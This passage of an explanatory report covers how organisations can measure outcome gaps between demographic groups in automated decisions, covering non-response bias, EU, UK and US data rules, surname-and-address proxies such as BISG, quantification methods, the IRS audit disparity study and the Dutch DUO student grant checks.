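Andrus and Villeneuve, who draw on the 2021 interviews, name cost and organisational risk as the most likely barriers to collecting demographic data, ahead of worries about privacy or data quality. Customers may be suspicious when asked for it. Legal departments tend to advise against collecting sensitive data unless the law demands it, and a company that discovers discrimination without a plan to fix it may have created evidence against itself. In 2023 the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, published a report on access to demographic data that examined two ways around these difficulties: estimating the data from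 proxies, and having intermediaries hold it on an organisation's behalf.

Organisations sometimes fail to test for unequal outcomes for reasons other than missing data. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, which spent four years investigating welfare fraud models in five European countries, that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. CNAF, the French social security agency, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Yet welfare agencies hold a good deal of information about claimants. Amsterdam, for example, produced separate results by gender, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood.

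### When people do not answer

Organisations that ask about ethnicity or disability usually make the question voluntary. A low response rate makes the measured gap in approval rates between groups less precise, but does not by itself bias it. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B answer, and approved and refused people in each group are equally willing to answer, the approval rates among those who answer are correct on average. Those rates are biased when willingness depends on the decision, and the gap between them is distorted when that dependence differs between groups.

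In the example below, each group has 1,000 applicants, and the organisation approves 500 from group A and 400 from group B throughout. At launch, 90% of approved applicants and 80% of refused applicants in each group answer. Two years later, only 50% of refused applicants in group B answer, perhaps because they have lost trust in the organisation.

| | Group A, both dates | Group B at launch | Group B two years later |
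|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and answered | 450 | 360 | 360 |
| Refused and answered | 400 | 480 | 300 |
| Approval rate among those who answered | 53% | 43% | 55% |
| True approval rate | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The monitor would report that a 10-point gap had closed and slightly reversed, although no decision had changed. The response rate is still 75.5%, so checking it against a minimum such as the UK government's 70% threshold would not have revealed the problem.

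The size of the error follows from two response rates, *a* among approved applicants and *b* among refused ones:

$$\frac{\text{approved who answer}}{\text{refused who answer}} = \frac{\text{approved}}{\text{refused}}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

As long as *a*/*b* is the same in both groups, the ratio of their odds of approval is right, even though each group's approval rate is wrong. For group A, *a*/*b* is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.13. For group B, *a*/*b* rises from 1.13 to 1.8.

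A monitor can't compute *a* and *b* for each group, because the records don't show which group the applicants who didn't answer belong to. The records do show the decisions on their applications. In the example, 490 people had not answered by the second date, and the organisation approved 90 of them, or 18%, compared with 54% of those who had answered. Reporting "not stated" as a separate group would therefore have exposed the problem.

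It would not have revealed the true gap, because group B's approval rate could be anywhere from 23 points below group A's to 24 points above it, depending on how the 490 divide between the groups. Contacting a random sample of the people who did not answer narrows that range most directly. Asking everyone when they apply also helps, since applicants cannot yet react to a decision, though people who expect a refusal may still be warier of the question.

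### European rules on sensitive data

EU data protection law treats some personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, as "special categories" that organisations may use only on specific legal grounds. Age and sex are not special categories, so a monitor can usually compare outcomes by age and sex under the ordinary rules.

The AI Act of 2024 gave one such ground to providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. It allowed them to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the ground to deployers, the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The change has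 been in force since 27 July 2026. It permits those newly covered to use the data for this purpose but does not require them to look for bias.

The organisation may use the data only when this is strictly necessary, and it must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. It must pseudonymise the data, restrict and document access, and keep other parties from seeing it. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

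That deletion rule suits a one-off repair better than years of monitoring. If an office finds a gap, corrects it and deletes everyone's ethnicity data, it can't sort those people's outcomes by group when they arrive a year later. It must collect new data to find out whether the gap has returned. The office can keep monthly totals for each group, which are enough to recompute an error rate but not to try a different cut-off or divide people into different groups.

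The ban on sharing ethnicity data causes a separate difficulty when the deployer buys its software, because the provider has the main duty to monitor performance but the deployer has the data. On a plain reading of the ban, the deployer would have to compare outcomes between groups itself and send the provider only totals. Amsterdam did roughly this for Lighthouse Reports, running the journalists' tests on its own records and returning aggregate results. The arrangement was slow, and the journalists had to trust the city's figures.

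The extension has raised privacy concerns. According to the National Law Review, the EU's two data protection bodies had advised in January 2026 that such processing should stay strictly necessary and clearly limited. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists special-category data among the areas where the final text weakens or complicates safeguards.

### Europe's monitoring duty and its dates

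AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the European Commission's online version of the amended text, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The article does not mention groups. The Act's requirements include examining data sets for bias, so there is a good argument that the analysis should break results down by group, but a provider could read the duty more narrowly. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans, which may settle the matter.

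The Act's rules on logs leave a similar gap. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but gives "no specific guidance" on which data to log, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short to check a lending decision when the loan defaults in its second year, or to check a two-year prediction of reoffending.

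The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender could therefore keep an older scoring model outside the monitoring duty by not changing its design significantly, even if gaps in outcomes between groups widened.

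### The position in the United Kingdom

In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 includes a legal ground specifically for equality monitoring, which lets an organisation use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to review whether it treats groups equally. The organisation may not use the data to make decisions about particular people, or in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and anyone can require it in writing to stop using their data. The British ground suits continuous monitoring better than the European one because it does not require the organisation to delete the data once a bias has been corrected, though the general limits on retention still apply.

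Public authorities in Great Britain also have a continuing duty to consider how their work affects equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force had looked at the people the software wrongly matched. But a privacy safeguard almost immediately deleted the data of people the cameras scanned, so the force did not know the race or sex of everyone scanned and could not calculate false positive rates for each group.

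### American lenders and disparate impact

Creditors in the United States generally may not ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, guidance from a federal bank regulator, lists exceptions for self-tests and for monitoring that other rules require, such as the requirement that mortgage lenders request race, ethnicity and sex. A bank can therefore compare its mortgage approvals using applicants' own answers, but for credit cards or car loans it usually has to estimate race from names and addresses. Comparisons using applicants' own answers should also become possible for small-business loans, because section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to collect data on applications from small, women-owned and minority-owned businesses. Lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply with the revised rule.

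While the limits on asking have stayed, one reason for measuring gaps has weakened. Disparate impact is liability for a practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this "effects test" from Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, and declared that the underlying statute does not recognise disparate impact at all, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. (NCLC, the National Consumer Law Center, opposes the change and represents plaintiffs against it.)

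The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October. Theirs was the second suit against it (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims by August, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

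Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns creditors not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the association is asking a federal court to strike down the state's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. Lenders with less to fear from their own findings may be more willing to monitor outcomes, but they have less reason to pay for monitoring if their regulator will not ask about it.

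### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have a bias audit and publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the audits "disparate impact" studies, because they cover only that kind of bias and only race and gender. They compare only selection rates or scores, so an employer can comply without learning whether its tool rejects good candidates from one group more often than good candidates from another.

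Few employers posted anything. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black (*NYC AI Audit Law*) could find results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance*, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers may still have been complying, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool or has ignored the law.

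In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city agency's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the agency handled complaints inconsistently, did little proactive enforcement, and has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

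### Whether to collect group data at all

The main argument for collecting group data is that unequal outcomes cannot be measured directly without it. A model that leaves out race can still treat races differently, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Andrus and Villeneuve note that such systems have often proved just as discriminatory as what they replaced. Without group data, organisations tend to learn of discrimination from individual complaints and then redesign the system in a hurry, while less obvious gaps stay hidden. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states and localities similarly left race out of their public health records, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until the data improved.

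Yet Andrus and Villeneuve wrote their paper largely to warn against collecting more demographic data. A list of people's ethnicity or sexuality can help someone discriminate, and the people most at risk are often those the monitoring is meant to protect. An organisation may later use the data for something its customers never agreed to. Facebook faced a public backlash after people learned that it had inferred users' "ethnic affinity". Fairness checks could also leave a welfare office holding more information about people it already watches closely.

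Categories can misrepresent people too. A single box for race or gender leaves out people who fit none of the options, and whoever chooses the options influences which kinds of unfairness a monitor can find. Recording errors usually make gaps between groups look smaller. If two equally large groups have approval rates of 50% and 40%, and clerks record one in ten people from each group as belonging to the other, the rates appear as 49% and 41%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

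Andrus and Villeneuve argue from cases and principles, and do not estimate how often any of these harms occurs. They say they are not arguing that demographic data should never be used. Their objections are strongest where an organisation has no plan to act on what it finds, since people then bear the risk without benefiting. They are weaker where the monitor works apart from the staff who make decisions, because the monitor needs to see only totals for each group. Some organisations go further and leave the group data with another body, or collect none and estimate group membership from details they already hold, such as a surname and an address.

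## Estimating group membership from names and addresses

A lender that may not ask car buyers about race still knows their surnames and addresses, which both help predict race in the United States. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses them to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. Federal regulators have applied BISG to lenders' records, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that it supported a $98 million fine against a car lender. Companies such as Meta also use it.

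### From a surname to a probability

BISG takes three steps. The analyst looks up the surname in a census table, which gives the share of people with that name in each group. The analyst then finds the neighbourhood from the address and works out what share of each group's members, nationwide, live there. Finally, the analyst multiplies the two figures for each group and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With r for the group, s for the surname and g for the neighbourhood,

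$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

| Group | Probability from surname | Members living in the neighbourhood, per 100,000 | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| White | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Other | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The neighbourhood figure is the share of the group's members who live in the neighbourhood, which is easy to confuse with the group's share of the neighbourhood's residents. If White people outnumber Black people five to one nationally, this neighbourhood has about six Black residents for every five White ones. Living there still raises the probability of being Black from 0.5 to 0.83, because Black people are much more common there than in the country as a whole.

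The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group, so that among Black people, for instance, knowing someone's surname doesn't help predict where they live. This can't be exactly true, because relatives often live near each other, and a broad category such as "Asian" covers communities with different surnames and different neighbourhoods. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used the method in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They call the assumption strong and probably false, but note that the method has performed well in many settings. They also added first names, which identify Black Americans better than surnames do.

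The method is least accurate for people whose names and addresses are not typical of their group, such as a Black person with a common surname in a mostly White suburb. In the tax data, taxpayers' estimated probabilities of being Black averaged 12.2%, which matches the census, but only 4.4% of taxpayers had a probability of 90% or more. A monitor that counted people as Black only at or above that level would find at most 36% of Black taxpayers (4.4 ÷ 12.2), and they would mostly live in heavily Black neighbourhoods.

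### Picking the likeliest group or weighting

An analyst can use the probabilities in two ways. A threshold estimator assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and leaves out everyone else. A weighted estimator splits each person across the groups according to their probabilities, so the person in the example adds 0.83 of a decision to the Black total and 0.11 to the White total.

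Suppose a lender serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poorer one has 30 of group A and 70 of group B. The analyst knows each person's neighbourhood but not their group. The policies in the first two rows come from Chen and colleagues.

| Lending policy | Approvals in richer area (A, B) | Approvals in poorer area (A, B) | True gap | Threshold estimate | Weighted estimate |
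|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighbourhood matters | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| B does better than A's members next door | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 points | 46 | 18 |
| A does better than B's members next door | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 points | 54 | 22 |

The threshold estimator treats everyone in the richer area as A and everyone in the poorer area as B, so it really compares two neighbourhoods. Its error for a group has two parts. Let p be the share of people labelled as the group who belong to it, and c the share of the group who get the label. Write m for an approval rate among members with the label (right), members without it (missed) or outsiders with it (wrong). The estimated rate is a mix of "right" and "wrong", while the true rate is a mix of "right" and "missed". Subtracting one from the other gives

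$$\text{estimated} - \text{true} = (1-p)(m_{\text{wrong}} - m_{\text{right}}) - (1-c)(m_{\text{missed}} - m_{\text{right}})$$

This is a simpler arrangement of the formula that Chen and colleagues prove. Under the policy in the top row, the lender refuses everyone labelled B and approves the 30% of B who are not labelled B. The error is −0.3 × 100, or −30 points, so the estimated approval rate for B is 0% instead of the true 30%.

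For the weighted estimator, let A be the person's group, u the group of interest, Y the decision (1 for approval) and Z the name and address. With many people, the estimated approval rate approaches the average of P(A = u | Z) × Y, divided by the group's share of the population. The true rate has the same form, with the probability replaced by actual membership, written 1(A = u), which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Among people with the same Z, the average of membership times decision equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. Therefore

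$$\text{estimated} - \text{true} = -\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{1}(A=u),\,Y \mid Z)\right]}{P(A=u)}$$

The covariance is zero if people with the same name and address fare equally well regardless of group. If members of group A fare better than their neighbours in group B, the weighted estimate is too low for A and too high for B, so the gap looks smaller than it is. This is a problem because unequal treatment of otherwise similar neighbours is one of the main things a monitor should detect.

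Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record the race applicants reported. The public file has no surnames, so they estimated race from census tract alone. The threshold estimator overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants were approved less often in tracts where their own group predominated. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made this worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. A lower cut-off was more accurate only because two opposite errors happened to offset each other. The weighted estimator understated the gaps.

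Full automation makes it possible to avoid this bias. If the proxy model uses every input that the decision software uses, people with identical inputs get identical decisions, so the covariance is zero and the weighted selection rates are right on average. This requires accurate probabilities for each combination of inputs, and estimating them takes a data set that records both the inputs and group membership. Estimated error rates can still be biased, because people with the same inputs can have different outcomes.

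### When the proxy cannot settle the gap

Kallus, Mao and Zhou studied what a monitor can conclude without assumptions about neighbours. As Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, the monitor has one file of decisions and proxies and another, such as a census table, of groups and proxies. Individuals can't be matched across the two files, so many combinations of group and decision are consistent with both. The bounds on the gap between groups are the smallest and largest values those combinations allow.

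In the lending example where members of B do better than members of A in the same area, the lender approves 73 people in the richer area. At least 3 of them must belong to B, because only 70 members of A live there, and at most 30 can, because only 30 members of B do. In the poorer area it approves 27 people, any number of whom could belong to B. B therefore receives between 3 and 57 of the 100 approvals. Since each group has 100 members, the gap in approval rates is between 94 percentage points in A's favour and 14 in B's.

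The range narrows when the proxy predicts group membership more accurately. If the areas were 95% A and 95% B, with the same numbers of approvals, the gap would lie between 36 and 56 points in A's favour. The range also narrows when the proxy predicts the decision well. If the lender approves everyone in one area and nobody in the other, the gap is exactly 40 points in the original example, even though the areas are mixed. When the proxy predicts neither group nor decision well, no method can recover the gap from these two files alone.

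Elzayn and colleagues calculated that in the tax data such bounds could not even show which group the tax agency audited more. They got a tighter range by pairing the weighted estimator with a regression, which fits a straight line to the audit rate as the probability of being Black rises from 0 to 1. The slope is the estimated gap. With D for the true gap, b for the estimated probability and B for actually being Black,

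$$D_{\text{weighted}} = D - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,B \mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)} \qquad D_{\text{slope}} = D + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,b \mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

The slope is too steep if, within each racial group, people with higher probabilities are audited more often, perhaps because they live in poorer neighbourhoods. If both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is a lower limit and the slope is an upper limit. If both are negative, the limits swap.

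The bounds depend on the assumption about signs. When members of A do better than members of B living nearby, the weighted estimate of 22 points and the slope of 135 enclose the true gap of 30, though the upper bound is too high to be useful. When members of B do better than members of A living nearby, the estimates are 18 and 115, and the true gap of 10 lies below both. Anyone who uses this pair of estimates therefore needs recorded race for some people to check the signs.

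### Counting groups without classifying individuals

Monitoring needs to know how many women a system approved, but doesn't need to know which applicants are women. Quantification is a branch of machine learning that estimates such shares directly. In one standard method, a crude classifier guesses each person's sex from other information. Tests on people whose sex is known show that it marks 80% of women as women, but also 30% of men. If it marks 45% of approved applicants as women, the true share p satisfies

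$$0.8p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.45 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 0.30$$

If the lender approved 600 people, about 180 were women. If the classifier also marks 60% of the 400 refused applicants as women, with the same error rates, the true share of women among those refused is 60%, or 240 women. The approval rate is then 43% for women (180 ÷ 420) and 72% for men (420 ÷ 580), although the classifier is too inaccurate to be much use for identifying any one person's gender.

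*Measuring Fairness under Unawareness via Quantification*, a shorter account by Fabris and colleagues, describes how an organisation would do this. The organisation collects group data from a small auxiliary sample, perhaps through a voluntary survey, and runs its decision model on those people. It then trains one quantifier on the people the model would approve and another on those it would refuse, and uses each to estimate the group proportions in the corresponding live decisions. It trains them separately because the underlying classifier's error rates may differ between approved and refused people.

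Researchers compared six estimators on census, credit card and COMPAS records. The hidden attribute was sex in the census and credit card data and race in COMPAS. Of the five sets of experiments, two varied the make-up of the training data, and one each varied the size of the auxiliary sample, its make-up, and the make-up of the live population. Across more than 700,000 estimates, quantification methods outperformed earlier approaches, including the threshold and weighted estimators, in all five sets. Two methods estimated the gap between groups precisely even though they classified individuals poorly.

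These results suit monitoring, where the population is bound to change. But the researchers simulated change by resampling the auxiliary and live data, which alters how many people from each group are among the approved and refused but leaves the people within each group much the same. Quantification is designed for that kind of change. If the women who apply next year differ from this year's in ways that affect the classifier, its 80% hit rate no longer holds and the estimated share is wrong. The experiments also covered only selection rates.

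### Race and tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated it for about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS had audited 780,627 of these returns by its ordinary methods. Using the weighted estimator, they estimated audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points and a ratio of 2.9. Using the regression, they estimated a gap of 1.34 points and a ratio of 4.7.

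To check that the true gap lies between these figures, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that both covariances were positive. The results changed little when the team recalibrated the probabilities, used addresses alone, or checked the signs in six more states. The gap was also similar in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018. The evidence is weaker for taxpayers who do not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and middle incomes, because the sign of one covariance was uncertain for this group.

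The disparity was largest among people who claim the credit. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, and in the team's main breakdown this difference accounted for 70% to 73% of the overall gap. Software selects most of these returns for audit without using race. Larger amounts of unpaid tax did not explain the gap, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported similar amounts.

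To find the cause, the researchers needed outcomes for people the IRS would not normally have audited. They used EITC claimants from a set of 71,878 returns that the agency had chosen at random and examined almost line by line. They then simulated different ways of choosing which 1.45% of claimants to audit.

| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
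| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the software looks for. The main IRS program for these returns looks for overclaimed credits, often for a child who does not meet the rules, such as those on where the child lived. Auditors found such errors on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The largest underpayments came mostly from people, disproportionately not Black, who had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit.

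Prediction errors widened the gap further. Choosing returns by predicted overclaims produced a gap about 60% wider than choosing them by true overclaims. One likely reason is that birth certificates more often lacked the father's identity for children claimed by Black taxpayers, which makes a valid claim harder to confirm. The real IRS models are confidential, so this explanation is based on imitations of them, but the imitation designed to detect overclaims produces audit rates close to the actual ones.

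Changing the target would make audits more expensive, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues found that the extra unpaid tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, but with the same number of staff, the agency might have to audit fewer claimants.

### What the tax agency did

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to the Senate's finance committee that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers disproportionately. That September, Werfel (2023), in *Prepared Remarks*, announced fewer postal audits of people claiming certain tax credits, an updated risk score and two trials of other selection methods.

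The responsible IRS division started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 in 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA). If a cut of that size lowers every group's audit rate by the same proportion, rates of 3.00% and 1.04% become about 1.4% and 0.5%. The difference between the groups halves, but Black claimants are still 2.9 times as likely to be audited, and that ratio can change only if the software chooses returns differently.

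The IRS began using its new scoring model in 2024. One of its trials tests audits of business expenses, to explore the finding that auditing more complex returns would raise more revenue with less disparity. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity and had not decided how it would use the results. IRS officials thought it was too early to report on the new model before most of the audits had closed. They agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

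GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, also faulted the IRS for counting an audit as having found an error when the taxpayer didn't reply. IRS research suggested that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because past results inform the next year's plan, the IRS could keep auditing people who don't answer letters over people who owe tax. GAO found risk scores that varied by sex and that nobody had updated since 2001. In January 2025, all six of its recommendations were still open.

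### When the proxy drifts and the system does not

Tables used to estimate group membership become less accurate as people move, marry and immigrate, so in annual monitoring the estimated gap can change while the true gap stays the same. A study of a single year can mostly avoid this problem. The tax study used first names from mortgage applications of 2007 to 2010, surnames from the 2010 census, and neighbourhoods from surveys of 2010 to 2014, which suit 2014 returns well enough.

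Suppose a system always approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, wherever they live. At launch, the north of a city is 80% A and the south is 80% B. Two years later, after many people have moved, the north is 60% A and the south is 60% B.

| | True gap | Weighted estimate | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20 points | 7.2 | 20 |
| Two years later, old census table | 20 points | 2.4 | 6.7 |
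| Two years later, new census table | 20 points | 0.8 | 20 |

The gap has not changed, but with the old table both methods estimate that it has shrunk by two thirds. A new table corrects the regression estimate but makes the weighted estimate worse, because addresses now predict group membership less accurately and the weighting spreads each group's decisions more evenly across both groups. An organisation that tracked only the weighted estimate could update its data and still wrongly report that the gap had nearly disappeared.

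An outdated table can also hide a real change. If the system instead approves 60% of people in the north and 40% in the south, regardless of group, the same moves narrow the true gap from 12 points to 4, but the weighted estimate with the old table stays at 12. The regression overestimates the gap even with an up-to-date table, because it wrongly attributes the effect of the neighbourhood to the group. It gives 33 points at launch and 100 points two years later with the new table.

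The best check is to ask a random sample of people for their group each year and compare the answers with the estimated probabilities. In the example, the old table gives people in the north an 80% probability of belonging to A, but only 60% would say they do. With 200 answers, the margin of error is about 7 points, small enough to detect this 20-point gap. The average probability across the whole city would not reveal the error, because it is 50% at both dates.

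The monitor can also calculate both covariances from the sample, which should include enough approved and refused people to estimate them well. As with any voluntary question about group membership, it is best to ask people before the decision. Old records linked from elsewhere are a weaker substitute. When Elzayn and colleagues matched 2014 tax returns to 2023 voter files from other states, they found far fewer matches than in North Carolina.

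Some checks need no new answers:

- Whenever a new census table arrives, the monitor can recalculate past gaps with both the old and new tables. A jump between the two series comes from the proxy, since the decisions are the same.
- It can track the share of people with a missing name or an address that the software cannot place. Elzayn and colleagues had all three pieces of information for only 73% of returns.
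- A bank can test the proxy on its mortgage applicants, whose race it has on record, before using it for car loans, though the two sets of customers may differ.

Ordinary margins of error leave out most of the uncertainty that comes from estimating group membership. The weighted estimate of the tax audit gap had a narrow 95% confidence interval, 0.81 to 0.82 percentage points, because it used 148 million returns. The true gap could still have been as large as 1.34 points. Publishing only the narrow interval will make small changes in the proxy look like strong evidence that the gap between groups has changed.

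### Whether to infer race at all

Inferring someone's race creates sensitive information about them, often without their knowledge. Andrus and Villeneuve rank inference among the riskiest methods for privacy, because people have no say in how the organisation categorises them. They expect it to spread anyway, since the law in many fields forbids asking about race but not estimating it. Fabris and colleagues add that proxy methods can learn and reinforce stereotypes, because they associate groups with traits. European rules on sensitive data may also cover inferred ethnicity.

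The usual reply is that the organisation already has the names and addresses, so it could infer race for worse purposes even if it refused to monitor, and refusing would leave unequal treatment hidden. The tax audit gap would have been very hard to measure nationally without a proxy. The IRS also separated measurement from decisions. Werfel stated in his letter that the agency had used the probabilities only to analyse past audits and would not use them to select anyone. For the validation, Treasury economists matched names to voter records in a closed environment, and the other researchers received anonymised results.

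This reply is persuasive only if such a separation exists. An office can create it by calculating the probabilities, adding them up and deleting the individual figures the same day, or by using a quantifier that is deliberately poor at classifying individuals. If it stores a race score in each customer's file, it has created the record that people feared when they declined to answer the question.

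## Measuring gaps while group data stays with someone else

If an organisation has no group records, another body that has them may be able to match them to the organisation's decisions. In 2023, journalists reported that fraud checks by the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, fell mostly on students from migrant families. DUO could not test the claim from its own files because it held no data on students' migration background. The national statistics office could test it because it records where residents and their parents were born.

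### The Dutch student grant checks

DUO pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used fixed rules to look for people who claimed the grant while living at home. The rules gave each student a score from 0 to 180, based mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. A 21-year-old registered 3 km from their parents normally scored 78 on the lowest vocational courses and 52 at university, and only the score of 78 counted as high risk. Staff then worked down a list for each region and chose by hand whom to visit.

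In May 2024 the statistics office returned figures on 1,401 groups of students, such as everyone in one age band or one risk category. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and gave no details of very small groups, so DUO never learned any individual's background. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms, analyses these figures for more than 300,000 students. The figures cover the whole process for 2014 and 2019, random samples for 2014 and 2017, and appeals for 2014, 2019, 2021 and 2022.

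The table gives rates per 1,000 grant holders, worked out from the published totals. "Non-European" means the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

| Per 1,000 students | 2014, non-European | 2014, all others | 2019, non-European | 2019, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 280 | 140 | 290 | 300 |
| Picked by hand for a check | 32 | 5 | 26 | 7 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 13 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
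| Visited, misuse found | 20 | 1 | 13 | 3 |

Algorithm Audit compares students with a non-European background with students of Dutch origin only, which gives similar ratios. In 2014, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely to be rated high risk, 6.2 times as likely to be picked by hand, and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

Most of the gap therefore arose after the software had rated students' risk. Even among students rated high risk in 2014, staff picked those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and identified the work instructions as a possible cause. These ruled out visits to student houses, for example, and treated registration at a relative's address as a reason to visit. The audit did not investigate which instructions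 contributed to the gap.

Excessive checking can't fully explain the large amount of misuse found among students with a non-European background, though Algorithm Audit names it as the main cause. In 2014 about 60% of visits to these students found misuse, compared with about one in six visits to everyone else, and checking a group more often doesn't make each visit more likely to find misuse. Misuse may have been more common or easier to spot in this group, or inspectors may have judged the same evidence more harshly. The random samples were too small to determine the reason. Whatever the reason, students with a non-European background had about three times as many visits per head that found no misuse as everyone else.

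Students with a non-European background also made up most of those who appealed, at 85% in 2014, 79% in 2019, 80% in 2021 and 83% in 2022. Their appeals succeeded as often as other students' did.

### Whether the gap changed between 2014 and 2019

In 2014, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk. By 2019 they were 0.9 times as likely, an apparent reversal of the gap. But students whose parents' address was unknown received no rating under the rules, and by 2019 about 70% of these unrated students had a non-European background, many of them migrants themselves.

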